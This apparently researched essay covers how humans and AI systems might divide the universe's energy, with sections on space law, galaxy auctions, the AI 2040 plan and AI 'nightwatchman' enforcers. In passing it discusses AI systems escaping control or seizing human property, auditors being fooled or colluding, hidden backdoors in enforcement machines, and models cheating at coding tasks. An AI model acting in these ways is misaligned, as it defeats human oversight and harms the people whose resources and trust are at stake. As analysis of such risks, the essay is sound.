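Even a store with a single legal owner may attract thieves. If the owner has a chance q of losing everything in each period, regardless of how much it has saved, its effective discount factor is b(1 − q). With b at 0.99 and a 1 percent risk of theft, the owner uses 1.99 percent of the store per period, about as much as two rivals sharing a store use together.

Long waits require much better security. Sandberg and colleagues considered a wait of 270 billion years, which would multiply the computing from each joule by about 270 million. For an owner with linear returns, that wait is worthwhile only if the yearly risk of losing the store is below about one in 14 billion. If the yearly risk were one in a billion, the store would almost certainly be gone before the owner woke up.

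Defenders may have the advantage partly because an invading fleet has to stop. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) points out that the attackers could use equipment at home to launch the fleet but would have to carry the fuel for braking. To brake from half the speed of light, a rocket whose exhaust moves at 5 percent of light speed would need to set out with about 59,000 tons for every ton that arrived. A perfect rocket, with exhaust at light speed, would need only 1.7 tons. Attackers who wanted to destroy a store instead of capturing it would not have to brake.

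Defenders can also fight with the energy that the attacker wants. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) models a contest in which the defender's spending makes the territory worth less to an attacker who wins. If a store holds 100 units and its owner uses 30 to resist, the attacker can capture at most 70. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that an owner could threaten to destroy everything, leaving an invader nothing to gain. The threat would not stop an enemy who mainly wanted to keep the owner from using the energy.

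An attacker could offset these advantages by concentrating its forces. Sandberg and colleagues note that once an attacker calls for help, the forces it can send against a single point grow with the square of time as the message spreads. They leave open whether this outweighs the defender's larger stockpile at home. All these arguments assume weapons and rockets that physicists can already describe, so they give only a weak reason to expect defense to win.

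Each owner can save energy as if it were alone if defense is easy, but if attack is easy, owners will use their energy early, spend it on weapons or try to strike first. *Against the Empire* (Ćirković, 2008) argues that even an arms race without a war would be wasteful, because military spending leaves a civilization with less for its real goals.

### Trading early use for late use

A patient party is at a disadvantage when anyone can draw on the store. Suppose one party has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.99. In the common-stock model, the impatient party uses 9.9 percent of the store in each period and the patient party 0.9 percent, so the impatient party ends up with 92 percent of all the energy. Both would gain from dividing the store only if the patient party's share were between 0.003 and 8.7 percent. If it were larger, the impatient party would rather leave the store open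 to both. A patient party therefore has good reason to want ownership settled before the sharing starts.

Parties that differ in patience have less to gain from trade once each has its own secure store of energy, because stored energy is available at any time and the impatient party can use its share faster. Differences in patience do create a gain from trade when a resource arrives on a fixed schedule, as starlight does for anyone who cannot store it.

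Suppose the stars provide 100 units of energy in an early era and 100 in a late one, and each party owns half of both. Both parties have logarithmic returns. Looking ahead from the early era, the impatient party gives the late era a weight of 0.1, and the patient party gives it 0.9. At the price where supply meets demand, a late unit trades for 0.39 of an early one.

| Party | Early use, without trade | Late use, without trade | Early use, with trade | Late use, with trade |
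|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | 50 | 50 | 63.3 | 16.1 |
| Patient | 50 | 50 | 36.7 | 83.9 |

This is as good as having 12 percent more energy in both eras for the impatient party, and 9 percent more for the patient party.

However, the patient party has to give up 13.3 units early in return for a promise of 33.9 later. When the late era arrives, the impatient party already has its side of the trade, and the era is no longer a distant future that it hardly cares about. It would then do better to break the promise and keep its 50 units. A patient party that foresaw this would refuse to lend.

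They could avoid the debt by trading stars instead of promising to pay later. The impatient party could take heavy stars, which are bright and burn out early, while the patient party took small ones that would last for trillions of years. Each would hold its full payment from the start.

But this would not remove the temptation to steal. Once the heavy stars had burned out, their owner would have little left, and the patient party would own nearly all the stars still shining. Separate stores lead to the same problem. If the two parties start with 50 units each and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, after 50 periods the impatient one has 0.26 units left and the patient one has 30. The patient party then holds 99 percent of the remaining energy, and the other side's descendants may not feel bound by the original equal division. If AI systems were the more patient party, humans would run out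 first.

### Why distance stops some fights but not others

The decline would at least be slow. If a civilization's supply halved every trillion years, the civilization would lose less than a trillionth of its supply each year. Most of the evidence on falling incomes and conflict comes from sudden shocks, in which the losses are far larger.

Expansion would also move many rivals out of reach. Once it is fully exponential, nothing can cross a gap wider than about 17 billion light-years. Two groups of galaxies now 50 million light-years apart will be that far apart in about 100 billion years, when distances have grown 340-fold. A fleet travelling at half the speed of light can cross a gap only half as wide, so its last chance to set out comes 12 billion years earlier. Sandberg and colleagues compare these growing gaps to moats and suggest that some civilizations might welcome them.

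The last 12 billion years before a gap becomes uncrossable could be dangerous. An attack launched in that time can still arrive, but the gap will then be too wide for an equally fast fleet to return. The victim could retaliate only if it saw the attack coming and responded early. The attacker could not bring anything home, so it would gain only if it cared about what happened in the other group for its own sake.

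Rivals inside one group would not have this protection. Gravity holds a galaxy together for up to 10¹⁹ years, about a hundred million times as long as neighboring groups take to separate. Attackers could also travel more slowly over these shorter distances, which would make braking much easier. At 1 percent of light speed, the rocket that needed 59,000 tons for each ton delivered would need 1.2 tons, and it could cross 100,000 light-years in 10 million years. A defender who was awake to see it leave would have nearly all that time to prepare.

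## Agreeing on shares before anyone knows who will be strongest

Rivals who divide a store of energy in advance don't have to race to use it up, but first they have to agree on the division. Agreement may be easiest while nobody knows who would win a fight, because a party that could lose everything has good reason to accept a guaranteed share, and no longer has that reason once it is sure of winning.

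### Why uncertainty makes a deal attractive

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives the example of the United States and China just before an intelligence explosion, when AI systems improve very quickly by doing AI research themselves. Each country has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. They could instead agree to take 5,000 each.

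Suppose both have logarithmic returns, so that 10,000 units are worth 4 (because 10,000 is 10⁴) and 1 unit is worth 0. An even chance of each is worth 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. The agreement gives each country 50 times as much. If one side's chance of winning is p, it would accept any guarantee above 10^(4p), and the other side any guarantee above 10^(4(1 − p)). The surplus is what remains after both have received that minimum:

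surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The leader would accept an even split until its chance passed about 92 percent.

News could also make the contest closer, which would raise the surplus, but on average news lowers it. Suppose the leader's chance is 90 percent today and will be either 81 or 99 percent next year, with equal probability. The surplus will be 8,256 at 81 percent or 879 at 99 percent, an average of 4,568, compared with 6,016 today. Forethought shows that news lowers the average surplus from any starting odds, provided today's estimate already reflects everything both sides know.

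The leader may still want to wait. Suppose the two would always split the surplus evenly, and the leader's chance is 80 percent now but will be 70 or 90 percent next year. A deal today would give the leader 5,789 units, but waiting is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 6,090. The other side would get 4,211 today, and waiting is worth only about 3,760 to it. Both would therefore be better off signing now if the other side offered the leader between 6,090 and about 6,240 units.

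Under linear returns, the surplus disappears. The leader would want at least 10,000p + (1 − p) and the other side at least 10,000(1 − p) + p. These add up to 10,001 at any odds, slightly more than there is to divide. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the winner's prize, there would be a surplus of 1,999, again at any odds. In that case, the parties should agree before they fight, but they lose nothing by waiting to see who is ahead.

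Humans and AI systems might value additional resources differently. If humans have logarithmic returns and an AI has linear ones, then at even odds humans would accept anything above 100 units, and the AI would concede up to about 5,000. If the humans' chance of winning were 10 percent, the AI would concede at most 1,000, and at 1 percent only 100. This seems to favor signing an agreement while humans are still strong. But if both sides already expect AI systems to overtake humans, the AI will bargain based on that expectation rather than the current balance of power.

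As in Fearon's example, overconfidence on both sides could prevent a deal. If both countries put their own chance of winning at 90 percent, each would demand 3,981 units, and they could still agree. At 95 percent, each would demand 6,310, and together they would want more than the 10,000 units available. Neither side would sign, also, unless it expected the eventual winner to keep its word.

People can also gain from agreeing on a division before they know how much there will be to divide. In another of Forethought's examples, two people each own half of a total that is equally likely to be 200 or 20 units. One has linear returns, and the other, who is more cautious, has logarithmic returns. The cautious person agrees to give up 30 units if the total is 200 and to receive 8 if it is 20. This raises the other person's average holding from 55 units to 66, and it improves the cautious person's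 prospects from the equivalent of a guaranteed 31.6 units to the equivalent of 35.5.

People could even bet on moral questions. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that resources can do a hundred times more good than they seem to could agree to receive another person's holdings if that turns out to be true, and to give up some of their own if it doesn't. In Forethought's example, the first person risks 6 units to gain 50, which nearly doubles the good they expect to do, and the other person also comes out slightly ahead. People can make these bets only before anyone knows the outcome.

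### What the law allows now

Governments have never agreed on shares of space. According to *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials*, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 lets all countries explore and use space with due regard for one another, but forbids them to claim sovereignty there or put nuclear weapons in orbit. *Developing a Global Order for Space Resources* (Hasin, 2021) points out that governments wrote these rules in the 1960s, when they had a narrower idea of what people could do in space.

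The treaty does not specify who owns material that someone digs up. A 2015 American law lets US citizens own and sell what they extract from the Moon or an asteroid, but explicitly makes no claim to the Moon or asteroid itself. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The distinction makes sense for a company that mines a few tons of ice, but it would mean little for a civilization that could take whole asteroids apart or surround the Sun with solar panels, since it could use up everything without claiming territory.

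The Moon Agreement of 1979 went further. It made the Moon a common heritage and called for an international body to share its resources among all countries, whether or not they could reach it (Common Wealth, *Star Wars*). Fewer than 20 countries have joined, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. The more recent Artemis Accords, led by the US, do little to settle even disputes between scientists and miners over lunar ice, as Cutie, Aravindan and Norlen (2023) note in *One Small Step*. Ünüvar (2026) reports in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* that a United Nations working group published a new draft of non-binding principles on space resources in September.

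In November 2026 President Donald Trump proclaimed outer space "the province of all humans" and open to permanent settlement by Americans. Scott Pace, a former White House space official, said this wording fits the 1967 Outer Space Treaty but does not legally make space a global commons (Smith 2026, *Trump Issues “American Declaration of Freedom in Space”*).

The rules for mining the deep seabed offer a better model for sharing. Ternier, in *Governing the Commons Beyond Earth*, tends to favor them over a system of mining rights for each state. Under the Law of the Sea Convention, a company from a rich country must propose an area large enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal value. An international authority then keeps one half for developing countries. The company does not know which half it will get, so it has a reason to divide the area fairly.

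The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *How to make the future better* that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could make it permanent by seizing unowned resources in the solar system, which might increase its energy supply a billionfold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists space governance among the major challenges that rapid AI progress would bring. Limiting how much of the solar system any one party could take would protect the weaker parties' bargaining position, even if nobody had yet decided who should own the rest of the universe.

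### Equal shares, auctions and existing wealth

There are about 20 billion galaxies within reach and 8 billion people, so an equal division would give each person two and a half. Equal shares for countries would give people in small countries more each than people in large ones. At a Foresight Institute event, James Bennett, a writer on space development, called the international division of radio frequencies a terrible way to divide a commons, because each entity got one slot and small nations ended up with large amounts of bandwidth.

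An auction would favor people who are already rich. The world's assets are worth roughly $500 trillion, so if everyone bid everything they owned, a galaxy would sell for $25,000. The table shows how many galaxies two people would get under different rules.

| Rule | Person with $1 billion | Person with $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares that nobody can sell | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Auction of everything | 40,000 | 0.4 |
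| Auction of a tenth, equal shares of the rest | 4,002 | 2.3 |

If people received equal shares and could sell them, the result would depend on the price. If most owners refused to sell for less than $1 million a galaxy, all the galaxies together would be worth 40 times as much as everything else people own, so the rich could buy at most one in 40. If owners sold for a few hundred dollars, the outcome would look much like an auction. Sales at very low prices might not last, since a later government could call them unfair and reverse them. Property rights may not survive that long anyway. *On owning galaxies* blames a lack of imagination for the idea that AI company shares will one day buy galaxies.

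Auctions have worked before for things nobody had thought to own. Forethought notes that the first American auction of radio spectrum raised more than $600 million, though people had treated the first serious proposal to sell spectrum as a joke. An auction of cosmic resources would also make early bets easier, because two people could put money aside now and let the winner bid with all of it. If governments instead handed out shares later, people would have to bet wealth they did not yet have, and courts in most common-law countries will not enforce a promise to hand over income from a contract that does not yet exist.

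### Releasing the endowment in stages

Negotiators could also start by dividing only a small part of the resources. Forethought suggests that an initial deal might cover just those likely to be useful within 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know what Antarctica was worth. The option of a review may have persuaded them to sign. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends that any major new institution expire unless its members renew it. It cites Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began under interim agreements, which helped to attract other countries, and permanent ones took effect nine years later.

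One proposal is to divide everything within 1,000 light-years now, then release one shell at a time, each 1,000 light-years thick. The first sphere contains less than a billionth of a trillionth of the volume reachable from Earth, so even a very unfair division of it would leave nearly everything still to be divided.

However, the first stage might determine the outcome of all the others. The sphere includes the Sun, and if MacAskill is right, whoever controlled most of the Sun's energy could dominate every later negotiation. Forethought makes a similar point about deals that expire. If one side is much stronger when the parties renegotiate, it can demand better terms, and the parties lose much of what they gained by agreeing early. Expecting this, they may race to be the strongest when the deal expires. Staged release therefore needs the nearest resources to be divided fairly evenly, even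 though they are a tiny part of the total.

### The AI 2040 plan and its critics

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a future in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues call this scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. Humanity delays superintelligence until 2040 and then has to decide who gets the stars. Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, says the team moved this material to an epilogue and a supplement because they feared that policymakers in Washington would find galaxy auctions too strange.

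The epilogue gives people claims to space resources, which they can exchange for assets on Earth. The supplement considers making them wait before they can sell, and also releasing a tenth of the resources immediately, a tenth after a century, a tenth after a millennium, and so on. If each wait were ten times as long as the last, the final tenth would become available after 10 billion years, still long before a civilization could reach half of the galaxies. Another idea is to give a tenth of the resources to people who behaved altruistically. Slavery and torture would be illegal in every galaxy, whoever owned it.

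One critic objects that the rich would buy up the claims and leave everyone else in a permanent underclass, even if its members were rich by today's standards. A thousand galaxies can support about a thousand times as much computing as one. The critic argues that if people eventually live as software, someone with one galaxy will die a thousand times sooner than someone with a thousand, because of how wealth happened to be distributed when advanced AI arrived. This will trouble people who value every extra year of life as much as the last. People who value each extra year less than the last might not mind much, since one galaxy could support an extremely long life. But another reader pointed out that unequal wealth can also become unequal power, because the largest owners could pay to change the laws in their favor.

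The critic compares the plan to Russia's privatization in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the nation's wealth. Forethought uses the same example. Most Russians were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about stock markets, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders ended up with most of the wealth. The comparison is fair if people receive their claims while they are poor or don't yet know what they could use a galaxy for. It is weaker if AI has already made everyone rich and can give them good advice.

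To prevent this, the critic would forbid people to sell their shares, borrow against them or lease them for thousands of years. Many countries already ban the sale of organs, and Americans cannot sign away their Social Security benefits. But a complete ban would also block trades that help both sides, such as swapping distant galaxies for nearby ones. A narrower rule could allow people to exchange one galaxy for another but not for anything else. Forethought suggests a cap instead, so that nobody could commit more than, say, 10 percent of their future resources in early deals.

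*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes a different part of the plan, in which a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, decides which AI training practices are unsafe. It objects that real agreements are supposed to limit what the strong can do by bargaining. The same objection would apply to dividing galaxies by bargaining power, which would give the weak little more than they could have gotten without an agreement.

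### What AI systems would receive

If AI systems want only what humans want, they need no share of their own. Plan A aims for such systems but also prepares for failure. According to Alexander, humans would be ready to trade with any AI that escaped or nearly escaped, instead of treating it purely as an enemy.

AI systems might also acquire shares without any special provision. If they could own property, as Salib and Goldstein propose, they could buy them from humans who wanted to sell. A ban on selling would protect humans from selling too cheaply, but it would leave an AI that wanted galaxies with no peaceful way to get them.

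A reserved share could solve this problem if AI systems would be content with a small one. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 10 percent chance of winning everything in the two-power example. With logarithmic returns, it would settle for anything above 2.5 units out of 10,000, or about 5 million galaxies. With linear returns, it would want about a tenth of everything, or 2 billion galaxies. Humans might well agree to give up 5 million galaxies but not 2 billion. They would also have to promise the share before the AI existed or could bargain for itself, so the AI would have to judge whether they would keep a promise they had made under no threat.

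### Deciding too early

People who divide the universe before thinking carefully may regret their choice. Forethought compares them to children, who cannot legally sign long-term employment contracts because they may not understand what they are giving up. A mistake could be permanent if people can no longer earn back their wealth by working. Another reader of *AI 2040* asks why the scenario's delegates don't have their AI systems solve moral philosophy before negotiating. One of the plan's authors replied that relying on AI this way is basically right, but that building AI good enough at philosophy may be very hard.

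If the parties wait for better philosophy, everyone may know who is strongest by the time it arrives. They could instead agree on shares early and decide much later what to do with them. They could even postpone settling space, since by Ord's estimate a year's delay loses only one part in five billion of the endowment. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) suggests holding back spacecraft until people have had time to choose rules for the colonies. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that an ungoverned rush to settle space could make it much harder for people to reflect together later. The parties could also agree to cancel an early deal if a future AI model they both trusted judged that one of them had badly misunderstood the terms.

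A serious worry about a deal with China is that it would give a dictatorship permanent power over an enormous number of future people, but refusing a deal also risks this. If each side is equally likely to win, refusing gives the dictatorship a 50% chance of controlling everything, so the expected number of people under its rule is about the same as under an equal split. People who care only about that number have no reason to prefer either option, but an equal split is better for anyone who wants to be sure that at least part of the universe is free.

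### Newcomers, copies and the rush to qualify

An equal division among people alive today would leave nothing for anyone born or built later, except what the first owners chose to give them. Holding back most of the endowment for later rounds would help, but it would also reward whoever created the most newcomers. If a later round gave everyone an equal share, one of two claimants could make 98 copies of itself beforehand, and together they would collect 99 percent.

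One suggested remedy is to count all copies of a person as one claimant. This works for exact copies, but someone could get around it by making slightly different ones or by raising many children to share the same goals. A stricter rule would make all descendants divide their ancestor's share. Nobody could then gain by multiplying, but someone born into a large family would start with almost nothing. Any rule that gives every newcomer a full new share also rewards people for making newcomers.

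A deadline can cause a rush of its own. If shares will depend on wealth or power at some future date, everyone has a reason to get as much as possible before then. The authors of *AI 2040* warn that people who expected this would spend the intelligence explosion jockeying for position instead of reducing its dangers. Suppose two parties will divide 100 units in proportion to what each spends on improving its position. If they spend x and y, the first party's net gain is

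100x/(x + y) − x

Each does best by spending 25 if the other also spends 25. They still get half each, but together they waste half of what they were dividing. With ten equal parties, the waste rises to 90 percent.

They could avoid this by basing shares on something nobody can change, such as each country's population in a past year. No one could then gain a larger share by growing richer, stronger or more numerous before the deadline. But a party that expected to pull far ahead would give up the larger share it hoped to win, so it would probably accept such a rule only while it still had real doubts about winning.

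## Keeping a division in force across cosmic distances

A party may agree to share because it doubts that it could win. If it later becomes strong enough to take everything, something else has to hold it to the deal. Within a country, courts and police usually do this. A division of galaxies would have to survive a period when AI systems may become stronger than any court, and then last for billions of years among parties too far apart to talk.

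### Whether property rights would survive

*On owning galaxies* argues that human property rights would end almost as soon as superintelligence arrived, because they are entries in government databases that matter only while someone with enough force backs them. The Aztecs had plenty of gold but weaker weapons than the Spanish, who took it. An AI that could overpower every government would have no more reason to honor a person's title to a galaxy than the Spanish had to leave the gold. Even an AI that respected contracts could probably talk the owner into signing the galaxy away, and one that cared about people might see no reason to preserve the existing distribution of wealth. *Dos Capital* is just as doubtful about Trammell and Patel's vision of descendants who own galaxies, and points out that the wealth tax Trammell and Patel propose would itself be a mild way of not respecting private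 property.

Scott Alexander, who wrote the introduction to Plan A, replied that property could survive if AI systems keep following their developers' written specifications, as a good employee follows instructions and obeys the law. People with a stake in the existing order would then still run governments and companies, and nobody would have time to replace that order. Other commenters answered that today's models cheat at programming tasks despite their specifications, and that the few people in control of a superintelligence could ignore everyone else's claims. One imagined such a group dividing the universe among its members and building the next generation of AI systems to keep each member out of the others' portions. That division might last, but the universe would belong to the people who controlled the AI rather than to shareholders or parties to a treaty.

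Another reply is that AI systems would protect property out of self-interest. Salib and Goldstein, who want AI systems to have the same basic private rights as corporations, rely on the gains from trade. In *The case for AI property rights* and a podcast interview, AXRP's *48* (2026), Guive Assadi relies more on fear. If AI systems own property and one group of owners loses everything, the others have to worry that they will be next.

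Suppose that humans own a fraction h of everything and AI systems own the rest. If the AI systems took the human share and divided it in proportion to what they already had, each would own 1/(1 − h) times as much as before. Let q be the added chance that each later loses everything to a stronger AI because the seizure made property less safe. With linear returns, the seizure is worthwhile only if

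(1 − q)/(1 − h) > 1

which means that q must be smaller than h. If humans owned 5 percent, an added risk of more than 5 percent would protect them. If they owned a millionth, almost any added risk would.

But q could be close to zero if AI systems clearly distinguished between themselves and humans. American settlers took land from Native Americans while continuing to respect one another's land titles. *On owning galaxies* expects the same of AI systems, which might respect one another's property but not humans'. Assadi's argument works best if AI systems differ so much in strength that the weaker ones expect to be treated as humans were.

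The skeptics are right that a property title is worth only as much as the force behind it. That is a reason not to rely on a treaty or a share certificate alone, but the parties might still be able to create the necessary force in advance.

### Holding two great powers to a deal

Forethought considers how the United States and China could enforce a division with no government above them. They could agree to grow in proportion and answer any small breach with a small retaliation. This makes the deal a repeated game, which works only if both sides are patient, each can see what the other has, and no single breach is large enough to win outright.

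Cold War arms control is a partial model. The SALT and START treaties limited nuclear arsenals, and the United States and the Soviet Union used satellites and on-site inspections to check compliance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also limited missile defenses, so that each side stayed vulnerable to retaliation. Similarly, two powers with advanced AI might each keep a way to disable the other's systems.

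Whether a division can be enforced depends on how quickly a cheater can pull ahead. Suppose a two-to-one lead would be decisive. A party that secretly outgrew its rival by 10 percent a year would need about seven years to reach it, so yearly inspections would catch it in time. During an intelligence explosion it might need only weeks, and Forethought worries that the crucial technology could be easy to build in secret. Between galaxies 2.5 million light-years apart, news of cheating takes 2.5 million years to arrive. A cheater that outgrew its rival by 0.00003 percent a year would have a two-to-one lead before the rival could detect anything.

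#### Machines that carry out the terms

Threats of retaliation are hard to believe if the victim would gain nothing by carrying them out. Each side could therefore hand the decision to an AI system that would retaliate even if its makers had changed their minds. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" was a crude version, meant to launch missiles after an attack had killed the country's leaders. An AI system could fit its response to the size of the breach. A party could also give an AI system the power to harm that party if the party broke the deal. This would allow some bargains that otherwise fail, such as a loan of energy that a patient party would refuse to make because the borrower would not repay it.

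The other side has to know that the machine works as its makers describe, because a party that expects to want a way out has a strong reason to build in a hidden one. A machine that nobody can overrule would also retaliate if it mistakenly detected a breach.

#### Inspections that keep secrets

An inspector who can confirm that a country is keeping its promises may also learn how to attack it. Advanced AI might solve this problem by inspecting everything and reporting only whether the terms have been kept. Commenters on *On owning galaxies* discuss how a galaxy's owner might use such an audit to prove that it was not running simulations of torture. One points out that an owner who controls the auditor's reports can falsify the results, while an outsider who controls them can use the audit as a weapon. Several auditors with divided control of the sensors, as at nuclear sites, would be harder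 to corrupt but could still collude.

Another commenter suggests that both parties help design a single auditor intelligent enough to notice attempts to fool it. Each party would then have to check the design for hidden flaws. Two equally skilled countries might manage that, but humans would struggle to check a design that a much more capable AI had helped create.

Even perfect inspection only detects cheating, and somebody must still be able to stop the cheater. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan's "radical transparency" would mostly help strong countries use force with better information.

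#### A shared enforcer

The two powers could build an enforcer together. Forethought imagines an impartial military run by AI systems that both sides designed and bound to the terms of the deal. If humans ran a world police force strong enough to restrain great powers, people would have a strong incentive to capture it, because whoever controlled it would rule. AI systems might be harder to capture if their designers could make them tamper-proof and both sides could verify this. The powers could also merge some of their functions, as European Union members did with trade policy, so that each came to depend on the other.

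Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work but is "more hopeful than not." All of it has to be in place before one side pulls far ahead.

### How far a punishment can reach

These arrangements suit powers on one planet, which can watch each other and respond quickly. Olson shows how little of that would remain in a civilization that spread across the universe. He treats the 16.6 billion light-years that light leaving today can cover, measured on today's map, as a budget. Every stage of a mission uses up the distance that light could have traveled in the same time. If a civilization expands at a speed v, measured as a fraction of light speed, settling a galaxy at distance R uses R/v. Each message between that galaxy and home uses another R. The greatest distance at which n messages can still pass, one after another, therefore satisfies

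R/v + nR = 16.6 billion light-years

The civilization eventually reaches a distance of v × 16.6 billion light-years. Since volume grows as the cube of distance, the share of its final volume that can exchange at least n messages with home is

1/(1 + vn)³

When n is 1, this fraction is one-half if settlement spreads at 26 percent of light speed. If it spreads any faster, no one at home will ever learn what happened in most of the settled places.

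Punishment takes longer than a message because a colony's misdeed has to become visible at home before something can travel back. The table applies Olson's budget to a colony that breaks the rules on the day it is founded. The last column assumes that the punishing fleet travels as fast as the original settlers did.

| Expansion speed (fraction of light speed) | Home can learn of the breach | A signal or beam from home can reach the colony in reply | A fleet from home can reach the colony in reply |
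|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 75% | 58% | 11% |
| 0.26 | 50% | 28% | 9% |
| 0.50 | 30% | 13% | 6% |
| 0.80 | 17% | 6% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 13% | 4% | 4% |

A colony that waits before breaking the rules is even safer, because the budget keeps shrinking.

Olson calculates that the Milky Way could exchange about 2,770 messages with NGC 300, a galaxy 6 million light-years away, before expansion ended contact, but only about 70 with the more distant Perseus–Pisces supercluster. Galaxies that gravity holds together, such as the Milky Way and Andromeda, face no such limit, but delay is still a problem. In the earlier example of a repeated game, parties cooperated only if they gave the next round a weight of at least 0.889. If the next round comes when a victim 2.5 million light-years away can first respond, a party has to discount the future by less than about one part in 20 million a year to give it that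 weight. A party that discounts the future by one part in a million a year gives the next round a weight of only 0.08.

Forethought illustrates the problem with two traders, Earl on Earth and Andy in Andromeda. Earl agrees to use some of his resources to create as much happiness as possible, which Andy wants, and in exchange Andy agrees to run copies of Earl. From far away, Earl cannot easily tell whether Andy's computers are running copies of him or something else. If he finds out that Andy cheated, by then he will have kept his side of the bargain for two million years.

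Olson's limit applies to punishment from home, and a wrongdoer's neighbors could act where home could not. Forethought expects them not to intervene, since fighting would use up resources and each would rather leave it to someone else. It cites an observation that historical empires held together with message delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia. Messages between galaxies would take far longer, so enforcement across most of the endowment will have to be local.

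### A guard on every spacecraft

In August 2026, Forethought proposed that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI to enforce the division of resources. It called this AI a nightwatchman, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and property and enforces contracts. The idea also appears briefly in the AI Futures Project's space supplement to *AI 2040*, as a way to stop colonies from seizing resources that belong to others.

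The nightwatchman would keep a decisive strategic advantage within its star system. To do this, it might have to monitor large industrial projects and the creation of any new superintelligence. It would stop settlers from launching probes without a copy of the nightwatchman on board, racing wastefully for unclaimed stars, creating suffering on an enormous scale, or endangering everyone else. One conceivable danger is vacuum decay, in which a change in the state of empty space would spread at light speed and destroy all matter in its path. Forethought cites an estimated chance of about 25 percent that an advanced civilization could trigger it on purpose.

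Settlers could otherwise govern themselves as they liked. They could ask the nightwatchmen to enforce contracts between star systems, so that Earl could trust Andy's promise. The nightwatchmen might also collect taxes for shared goods, so that owners couldn't leave others to pay for them.

The guard would be the strongest power in every system, which answers the skeptics' objection about force. The parties would also have to honor the agreement only until the probes leave. The guard has to travel with the first capable probe, because one sent later might never catch up, or might arrive when the colony is already too strong for it.

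Such a guard would be most needed for a division between humans and AI systems if people could not reliably control AI, but that is also when it would be hardest to build. Making a superintelligence follow a short list of rules forever would require solving much of the problem of controlling AI. Without that solution, a nightwatchman might try to take galaxies for itself.

#### Changing the rules

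Forethought wants nightwatchmen to accept new rules from legitimate authorities. For example, everyone might vote to add a prohibition, or scientists might discover a new way to destroy the universe. Forethought leaves open who would vote and how. It also expects few urgent updates, because people would probably have learned most of the relevant physics before leaving the solar system.

Distance would limit how far any later change to the rules could spread. By Olson's figures, a message sent about 11 billion years from now, when distances have doubled, could reach only about a seventh of the volume that a message sent today could. After that, different regions would increasingly have different versions of the rules.

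The nightwatchmen could also switch themselves off once all the reachable stars had owners and groups of galaxies had drifted too far apart for a disaster to spread between them. Most lives might come after that point, so only a small fraction might be lived under surveillance. Forethought concedes that nothing would then prevent local suffering. Owners within a single group of galaxies would also lose their protection from each other, though they would still be within each other's reach.

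#### What could go wrong

Forethought's first worry is lock-in. A long list of rules that nobody can easily change might prevent moral progress, but people could find ways around a short list, or corrupt one that was easy to change. An unfair division of shares could also be locked in, because nobody could rebel against it if nightwatchmen enforced it. One reader suggests learning by trial before anyone leaves. People would receive ten times their present resources, see what went wrong, and then receive ten times more. About seven more such steps would bring them to their share of the Sun's output.

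All the nightwatchmen could also have the same flaw. At least 10²¹ stars are within reach, so people could expect no failures only if the chance of failure in each system were well below one in 10²¹. Four independent safeguards that each failed in one system out of ten million would be enough, but copies of the same software are not independent.

Using different designs limits how far a flaw can spread but makes it more likely that some design has one. If each design has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal flaw, using a single design means a 0.1 percent chance that every guard fails. With a thousand designs, the chance that at least one is flawed rises to 63 percent, but each flaw affects only a thousandth of the guards. Many designs are probably better for enforcing property, because a few thefts would leave most of the division intact, but a single design is better for preventing vacuum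 decay, because one failure anywhere could be enough to cause it.

Forethought also worries about surveillance. It would not trust any present government with this power, since a system that finds terrorists can also find dissidents. It hopes people will eventually be able to build AI systems that provably enforce only the agreed rules, and says it would probably oppose the plan if they could not. Even with such systems, nobody could leave the agreement by leaving the solar system. The plan would thus rule out the "limitless possibility for escape from world politics" that the investor Peter Thiel, whom Forethought quotes, sees in outer space.

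### Whether possession or attack decides

The need for guards depends partly on how well owners can defend themselves. Wiblin's *War in space* draws on an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge to describe a war between two neighboring galaxies with fully developed technology. The attacker could combine the power of its stars into a laser that would destroy the Earth in microseconds, with no warning. But if the galaxies were 2.5 million light-years apart, the attacker's information about its targets would be 5 million years old by the time the beam arrived. The beam could hit stars and planets, which move predictably, but not habitats that kept changing course.

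Fast projectiles could steer toward moving targets. But at 90 percent of light speed, they would arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from their launch, and the defender would only have to nudge them off course. Wiblin concludes that a prepared defender would almost always survive, and that the universe would probably settle into a stable division in which whoever settles a galaxy first keeps it. Being prepared means scattering habitats at random, and these use a star's energy less efficiently than structures built around it.

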